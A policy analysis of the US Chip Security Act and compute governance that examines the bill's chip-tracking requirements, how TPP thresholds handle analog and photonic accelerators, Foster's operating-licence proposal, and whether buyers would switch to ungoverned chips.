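Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November it was also in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

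On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to its inclusion in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, whose sources said it had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill. Enactment looked likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

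### What exporters would have to do

The fullest recent version is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill. The final text may differ in detail. Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement would be due by December 2027.

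In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement about its chips, not a device's signed report about itself. The table calls the company's statement a "company certification". The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Accepted method | Source of the evidence | What the accelerator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Checks at the approved destination | A serial number or other identifier |
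| Periodic company certification | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable | Nothing, if the company keeps continuous control of the chips |
| Delay-based location check | A trusted landmark server | A protected key, signing software or firmware, and a connection |
| Another method the Secretary accepts | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

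Audits and certifications would work for a photonic accelerator as well as for a GPU. Google could probably certify the TPUs in its own foreign data centres without giving anyone access to their security chips. It is less certain that AWS could certify the Trainium chips it installs in a customer's building, because it would have to show that it securely controlled their operation, repair and disposal.

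Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects, while claiming no legal expertise, that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection applies to any kind of chip. The wording also allows surprise visits, so Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations.

The bill is unlikely to make chipmakers add protected keys to chips that lack them. According to the June text, nothing in it directs the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. So if a start-up's analog accelerator had no protected key, Commerce would probably rely on audits.

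The bill also does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to disable smuggled chips, or to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It does not ban such requirements either, because it leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law intact.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier and more ambitious marked-up draft, shows two subjects for government study that the June 2026 text omits: methods of verifying workloads, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June text still directs Commerce to study better mechanisms within two years and allows it to require them up to two years after that, so stronger requirements might not arrive until about the end of 2030.

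### Reports and records

The duty to report problems has become less certain with each version. The 2025 draft would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. In the committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to include a duty to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty.

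Requiring companies to report failed checks would be much more useful to a regulator than requiring reports only when they have credible information, since a smuggled chip may just stop responding. The June text gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they report. Without a deadline, an exporter could treat a chip's failure to respond as a technical fault indefinitely.

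Commerce could also choose to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and could require companies to supply the information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would have little time to visit data centres, so companies would presumably do most of the auditing.

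### Total processing performance

The bill covers products that the US export control list places under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. It also covers 4A090, which includes computers, and related entries ending in ".z". Entry 3A090 rests on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

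An H100 can perform 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,980 × 8 = 15,840

A Commerce Department rule on foreign data centres, prepared in late 2026, uses the same unit. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

Multiplying operations per second by bit length lets regulators compare chips that use different number formats. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and half as many 16-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 4,992. Its ordinary 32-bit units perform 19.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of only 624, so the result depends on which arithmetic units the exporter counts.

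Take 4,800 as the threshold for a single chip. The A100 exceeds it by 4%, and the H100 is more than three times over. Analog hardware of the sizes described so far would have trouble reaching it. An array with 256 inputs and 256 outputs that completed a billion products per second would perform 131 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits,

131 × 8 ≈ 1,050

A chip with five such arrays would have a TPP of about 5,240, which is over the threshold, but five chips with one array each would not exceed it.

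Lightmatter's photonic processor has 65,536 weights across its four cores, the same number as that single array. To reach the TPP threshold of 4,800 with 16-bit operations, it would have to perform 300 trillion operations per second. It performs 131,072 operations in each pass through all four cores, so it would need about 2.3 billion passes per second. At 1 billion passes per second, its TPP would be about 2,100, less than half the threshold.

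Bit length is also harder to define for an analog core. If the 256-row array handles 8-bit numbers in four weight slices and eight input slices, a full product takes 32 passes. The array then performs about 4.1 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 33. A regulator who treated every pass as a two-bit operation would calculate a TPP of 262. Using the number format at the controller's digital input would avoid this discrepancy, because that is the precision available to users.

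### Whether analog arithmetic counts

An even larger discrepancy arises if a classification counts only digital processing units, because the multiplications inside an analog array or photonic core would add nothing to the total, however fast the core was. If the classification also covers analog computing units, those multiplications are counted like any others.

In Meyer and colleagues' photonic prototype, digital circuits did between 1% and 2.5% of the work. The table compares the two ways of counting for a hypothetical future photonic accelerator that matches an H100 and whose digital circuits can supply 1% of its peak arithmetic.

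| Accelerator | TPP if all arithmetic counts | TPP if only digital arithmetic counts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Five analog arrays on one chip | 5,240 | Only what the surrounding digital circuits add |
| Hypothetical photonic accelerator as fast as an H100 | 15,840 | 158 |

If only the digital parts counted, the hypothetical accelerator would have to be about 30 times as fast as an H100 to reach 4,800 TPP. The rule on foreign data centres would have the same gap. A data centre would reach 12 million TPP with about 760 H100s, but would need about 76,000 of the photonic accelerators.

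A regulator could argue that any chip with a digital controller is a digital processor, and that its total should include everything the controller directs. That would bring in IBM's 64-core chip, whose arrays share their silicon with digital logic, and probably Lightmatter's package, but not a photonic chip shipped without a controller. An exporter would argue the opposite, so the outcome would depend heavily on the wording in force on the day of export. To avoid the dispute, a regulator could define a processing unit by the operations it performs, whether it uses transistors, currents or light.

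The Chip Security Act could cover an analog accelerator even if 3A090 did not. Huizenga's June text adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" to its list of classifications. The 2025 draft extended coverage only to products under successor or similar classification numbers. A photonic accelerator that ran the same models as an H100 at the same speed would be functionally equivalent in the ordinary sense. But the text does not define equivalence, so a small company might not know it was covered until Commerce said so. A list of examples in the regulations would help.

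The June text also excludes some products regardless of how they compute. It leaves out products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would probably not cover the EN100, EnCharge's chip for laptops and workstations. It also leaves out ordinary CPUs and network switch chips. The bill would therefore not require switch makers to limit bandwidth between accelerators or CPU makers to provide signed replies, though a regulator could still accept a signed reply from a host CPU as evidence about a covered server. Export thresholds for data converters are separate and do not bring an accelerator under the bill.

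The Secretary may waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other export powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary must first give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. A large volume of foreign analog accelerators could therefore become a reason to relax the rules for American GPUs.

### The industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued, in a letter that CAIS Action Fund criticises, that the technology needed years of further review and validation at a global scale before the bill took effect.

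CAIS Action Fund replies that prototypes already run on H100s, and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible to develop. It also points out that nobody can demonstrate the technology worldwide before deploying it, so the associations have set a condition that the bill's supporters cannot meet.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require its tracking software at many foreign cloud companies is better evidence, because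 the company announced it publicly.

All of this concerns Nvidia's GPUs, which already have protected keys. The association is right that delay-based checks are untested on analog accelerators without such keys, but the bill would not force the makers of those chips to use that method. The June text limits Commerce to techniques feasible when the bill becomes law, and it accepts audits, which companies already know how to carry out. The association's objection therefore supports phasing in delay-based checks for new types of chip, but it is a weak reason to reject the whole bill.

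### Foster's proposal for operating licences

The Chip Security Act would only show where chips were, and could not stop one that had reached a smuggler from operating. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

In 2025, Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules on both tracking and licensing. The licensing rules would prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. Congress has so far taken up only tracking.

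If the new proposal had a processor check its licence only when it joined a network, an owner could keep an isolated cluster running without a licence. Petrie's design avoids this gap because the chip checks its licence at startup and the allowance the licence grants runs out.

Foster's party will control the House from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there. Industry would probably resist licensing more than it resisted tracking, since a faulty licence system could shut down a customer's data centre. The bill would also need its own definition of an advanced processor. If it borrowed a measure that counted only digital arithmetic, an owner could run a fast photonic accelerator without a licence.

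## Substitution toward hardware without the mechanisms

Foster's licensing proposal, like the Chip Security Act, would bind only companies that sell chips under American law. Because of this limit, critics of hardware governance often object that buyers will use other chips if they dislike the mechanisms governments put into the firmware and enclaves of Nvidia's GPUs.

This bypass argument has four premises: accelerators without any governance mechanism exist, they are good enough for the buyer's work, the buyer can get them in quantity, and switching to them costs less than complying. All four have to hold for the same chip and the same buyer. For example, a slow chip may be good enough for a company that runs a finished model but useless to one that trains a frontier model.

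### Chips already sold

The closest substitute for a GPU with these mechanisms is the same GPU from a year earlier, without them. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has pointed out that a mechanism covers only the chips that contain it, and that chips sold earlier keep working. The essay *can hardware save us from software* adds that these older chips become harder to replace or retrofit as manufacturers produce more of them.

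Legacy chips are clearly good enough. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or 29 days. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same old chips each year.

Legacy chips, which lack the mechanisms, should quickly become a smaller share of the world's computing power. If total capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanisms, legacy chips would supply half of that capacity after one year and an eighth after three, even if none of them broke. Their owners would be far behind the frontier but could still train models above a fixed threshold.

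Some older chips could also gain location verification. The heise article *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that Nvidia was examining whether to extend its location software from Blackwell to the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere. Owners would have to install the software.

A newcomer who wants legacy chips in quantity must buy them from someone who is probably using them. Buyers in China pay high prices for such chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist, bought two H200s for 796,000 yuan in September 2026 and two more for 874,700 yuan in October, according to procurement notices described in CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. The October price was about $61,500 per chip at the exchange rate in The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200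 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. That is about twice the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, although the H200 is a newer chip.

Estimates of the total supply differ partly because they count different products. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who think that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Either number would be enough for several big training clusters, but only if the chips end up in the same place.

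### Chinese digital accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important Chinese substitute, and smaller designers such as Cambricon also sell accelerators. Foreign regulators do not govern these chips, but Beijing could put mechanisms into their firmware.

Individual Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report from October 2026, says that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, acknowledges this. It also cites analysts who put the latest versions at only a small fraction of the performance of Nvidia's top products. Xu also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but this is Huawei's own estimate and he gave no sales figures.

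Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. It told a conference in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 clusters of its older 910C chips and that its networking would soon support 100,000 chips in a single cluster, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A cluster like that may match an Nvidia system in total speed, but it needs more chips and probably more electricity to do so.

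Whether Chinese chips are good enough substitutes depends on the work. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia hardware and then run the finished models on domestic chips. CAIS Action Fund says that DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips and failed, though the group is campaigning for the bill and has reason to stress Huawei's weaknesses. Software is part of the difficulty, because developers have to adapt and retest training code written for Nvidia's GPUs. Most governance proposals target training, so the mechanisms would apply mainly to the work for which the Chinese substitutes are weakest.

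Supply is also tight. CAIS Action Fund's estimate that Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips a year is probably out of date, because DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, and it recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming scarce components. US export controls have cut Huawei off from the newest memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

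A buyer outside China has little chance of getting Ascend chips in bulk, though a Malaysian cloud company that disliked Nvidia's tracking software might get a few. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but Xu said it had no plans for large-scale exports while demand in China exceeded supply.

This could change before the mechanisms are ready. Huawei says that each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the last, with new ones due in 2027, 2028 and 2029. That would make the 2029 chip about eight times as powerful as today's, although Nvidia's chips will improve too. Ansari found serious disagreement about how far behind China is, with some authors saying its chipmaking is generations behind and others describing its chips as close to parity with recent Western designs. He argues that hardware governance is possible only while a few companies dominate advanced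 manufacturing, so the mechanisms that need the most development may arrive too late.

### Analog and photonic processors

Fewer of the premises hold for analog and photonic processors than for Chinese digital chips. These processors exist mostly as prototypes or small products. Meyer and colleagues project that their photonic prototype would need about 250 times as much energy per operation as an H200. IBM's 64-core analog chip has run small image classifiers, but a large language model would need thousands of these chips.

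EnCharge's EN100 is closer to a useful substitute for running small models. Its laptop version has enough memory bandwidth that an 8-billion-parameter model would generate about eight tokens a second for a single user. That would be enough for a private assistant, but a company serving millions of people would choose other hardware.

The most impressive numbers are projections. Neurophos, an American start-up, says its planned photonic processor will far outperform GPUs. Claims like this usually concern the peak speed of the optical core, while a buyer needs to know how fast a complete machine runs a real model. If a fraction d of the work stays in digital circuits and the core does the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

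1 / (d + (1 − d) / k)

In one of Meyer and colleagues' classifiers, digital circuits did 2.5% of the work. A core that did the rest 100 times faster would speed up the whole job 29-fold, and an infinitely fast core would speed it up only 40-fold. A measurement of a whole language model, including converters and memory, would be much better evidence than another projection.

Supply is the other obstacle. Older foundries could make many of the parts for data-centre photonic processors, but nobody yet sells these processors in volumes close to Nvidia's. For now, a buyer who wanted to avoid governance would do better with smuggled GPUs.

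### How much performance a compliance burden uses up

Suppose a governance mechanism adds a fraction b to the cost of a chip and slows it by a fraction s. An ungoverned chip costs k times as much as the governed one did before the mechanism. The two have the same cost per useful operation when the ungoverned chip's relative speed is

r = k × (1 − s) / (1 + b)

The table uses this formula for an ungoverned chip that costs the same (k = 1). The slowdowns come from Asad and Grunseid's measurements of Blackwell's encryption, and the hardware costs come from Aarne and Petrie's example. The last row combines the two, which nobody has tested together.

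| Burden | Added cost | Slowdown | Speed at which the ungoverned chip breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers at $900,000, shared by a million $30,000 chips | 0.003% | None | 99.997% |
| Encrypted inference on eight GPUs | None | 3% | 97% |
| One set of security hardware | 5% | None | 95% |
| Encrypted training on eight GPUs | None | 13% | 87% |
| Security hardware from two rival blocs, plus encrypted training | 10% | 13% | 79% |

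If a substitute costs the same but is half as fast, switching saves money only if compliance more than doubles the cost of the governed chip. A location check adds far less than that, even if the maker's staff and support cost many times as much as the servers. The heaviest burden in the table raises the cost per operation by 26%, less than half of Huawei's 60% price rise.

But price matters as much as speed. A chip with half the speed at 55% of the price costs only 10% more per operation, so a fairly modest compliance burden could persuade buyers to switch to it. Slower chips also tend to use more electricity for the same work, which the formula leaves out.

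Moving software to a new chip adds a one-time cost. Assuming this cost is $20 million, a buyer of 1,000 chips would pay $20,000 per chip, and a buyer of 160,000 would pay $125. If the mechanisms impose a 5% burden on a $30,000 chip, avoiding them saves $1,500 per chip, so a buyer would need more than about 13,000 chips to save money overall, even if the new chips were as fast and cheap as the old ones. The largest buyers therefore have the most reason to switch, and they are also the easiest for a regulator to find.

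Owners may worry more about losing their chips than about paying for security hardware. Suppose an owner expects to use a chip for four years but sees a 5% risk at the start of each year that a regulator will permanently stop renewing its licence. The expected working life falls to

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 3.5 years

That is a loss of 12%, more than the cost of two sets of security hardware. A rival government might estimate a far higher risk, in which case no discount would make the governed chip attractive. Location checks that cannot stop a chip from running cause much less of this loss, so the bypass argument is stronger against operating licences than against tracking.

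### How China has reacted

China's reaction to Nvidia is the most commonly cited evidence for the bypass argument. At the end of July 2025, two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips, including technology to track them and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied the accusation and, according to heise, called a kill switch "an open invitation to disaster."

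China then restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200, which the United States was willing to approve for export case by case from January 2026. In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The first deliveries followed in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026, citing Reuters).

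Fear of tracking could explain some of China's limits on the H200, since cybersecurity was among the concerns behind them, but industrial policy explains more. In December 2025, Beijing was already considering requiring companies to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs, which would protect domestic suppliers whether or not the foreign chip had a tracker. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw the July decision as temporary relief for a shortage of training hardware, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The H200 also predates Blackwell, so location checks for it were at most a prospect when China was restricting it.

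Nvidia's sales figures also provide little evidence about the effect of tracking, because Nvidia, rather than its buyers, ended the sales of licensed chips to China. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason.

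Beijing's protests mostly concern measures other than chip tracking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its response to a package of three bills, of which only the Chip Security Act is about tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools. In November, China threatened countermeasures against new US rules on renting chips abroad and on shipments through Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Those rules cut off access to chips, which gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Ascend even without tracking.

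A fair test would offer similar buyers the same chip with and without a mechanism. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States may come close to this. It would be evidence of substitution if many of these companies delay orders or move to AMD before the requirement takes effect, while exempt companies do not.

### The "ITAR-free" satellite

The satellite industry offers an older precedent. In 1999, the United States put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its export rules for weapons. A satellite with American parts then needed arms-export approval and could not go to China for launch. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning built without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

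American manufacturers blamed the rules for a large loss of market share, and the government moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export controls in 2014. The size of the loss is disputed. The rules took effect shortly before the telecommunications boom collapsed, European manufacturers were already becoming stronger competitors, and in a market with few orders a year, one or two contracts can change everyone's share.

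The precedent shows that a manufacturer will design a product around a regulation if enough customers ask for it, but also how difficult that can be. In 2013, the US government found that an American supplier had sold controlled parts without the right approval, and that some had gone into the "ITAR-free" satellites. Thales Alenia Space dropped the product line. Avoiding Nvidia is probably harder, because a buyer has to replace the software as well as the parts. The satellite rules delayed or blocked sales, so they are a better guide to the effects of an export ban than of a location check.

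### Replies to the bypass argument

One response is to impose the same duties on every vendor. If AMD, Google and Nvidia all have to support location checks, a buyer cannot avoid them by switching between those vendors. An American export rule cannot bind Huawei, but a country could regulate the data centres on its own territory and require any large accelerator there to attest, whoever made it. Such a rule would also cover legacy chips. It would need governments that wanted to enforce it, and China would not do so to help the United States.

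Another reply is that buyers want some of these features anyway. CNAS (2024) points out that similar mechanisms already stop unauthorised apps from running on iPhones and let Google check that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. A bank may prefer a GPU with a root of trust and attestation to protect its customers' data, even at a slightly higher price. But those buyers choose who receives the attestation reports. The same bank might object if a foreign regulator received them, and it has no commercial reason to want a licence that someone else can withhold.

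Shared standards would address the fear of hidden functions. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms that are fully open source and auditable so that every party to an agreement could trust them. With an open design, China's regulator could have examined the mechanism itself in 2025 and would not have had only Nvidia's denial to consider. China could still object that the United States might use a well-understood mechanism against it.

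CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would instead keep countries buying American chips, because export officials could approve more sales. Without checks, it says, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve them and accept smuggling. This argument holds for buyers who could not otherwise get GPUs at all. Malaysian and Thai companies have been in roughly that position since the United States restricted shipments to Southeast Asia in November, and many would presumably accept a tracker in exchange for chips. The argument does not apply to a Chinese developer to whom the United States will not sell Blackwells on any terms.

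Only multilateral adoption would deal with Chinese accelerators directly. If both governments put an agreed mechanism into the chips made under their control, Huawei's chips would have it too, and buying them would no longer be a way to avoid it. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any arrangement that gives a few chipmaking states control over their data centres. One possible remedy, which he takes from Petrie and colleagues, is to require all or most of a defined group of governments to approve certain training runs in advance. Nobody has worked this out in detail, and inspectors would still have to deal with the legacy and smuggled chips.
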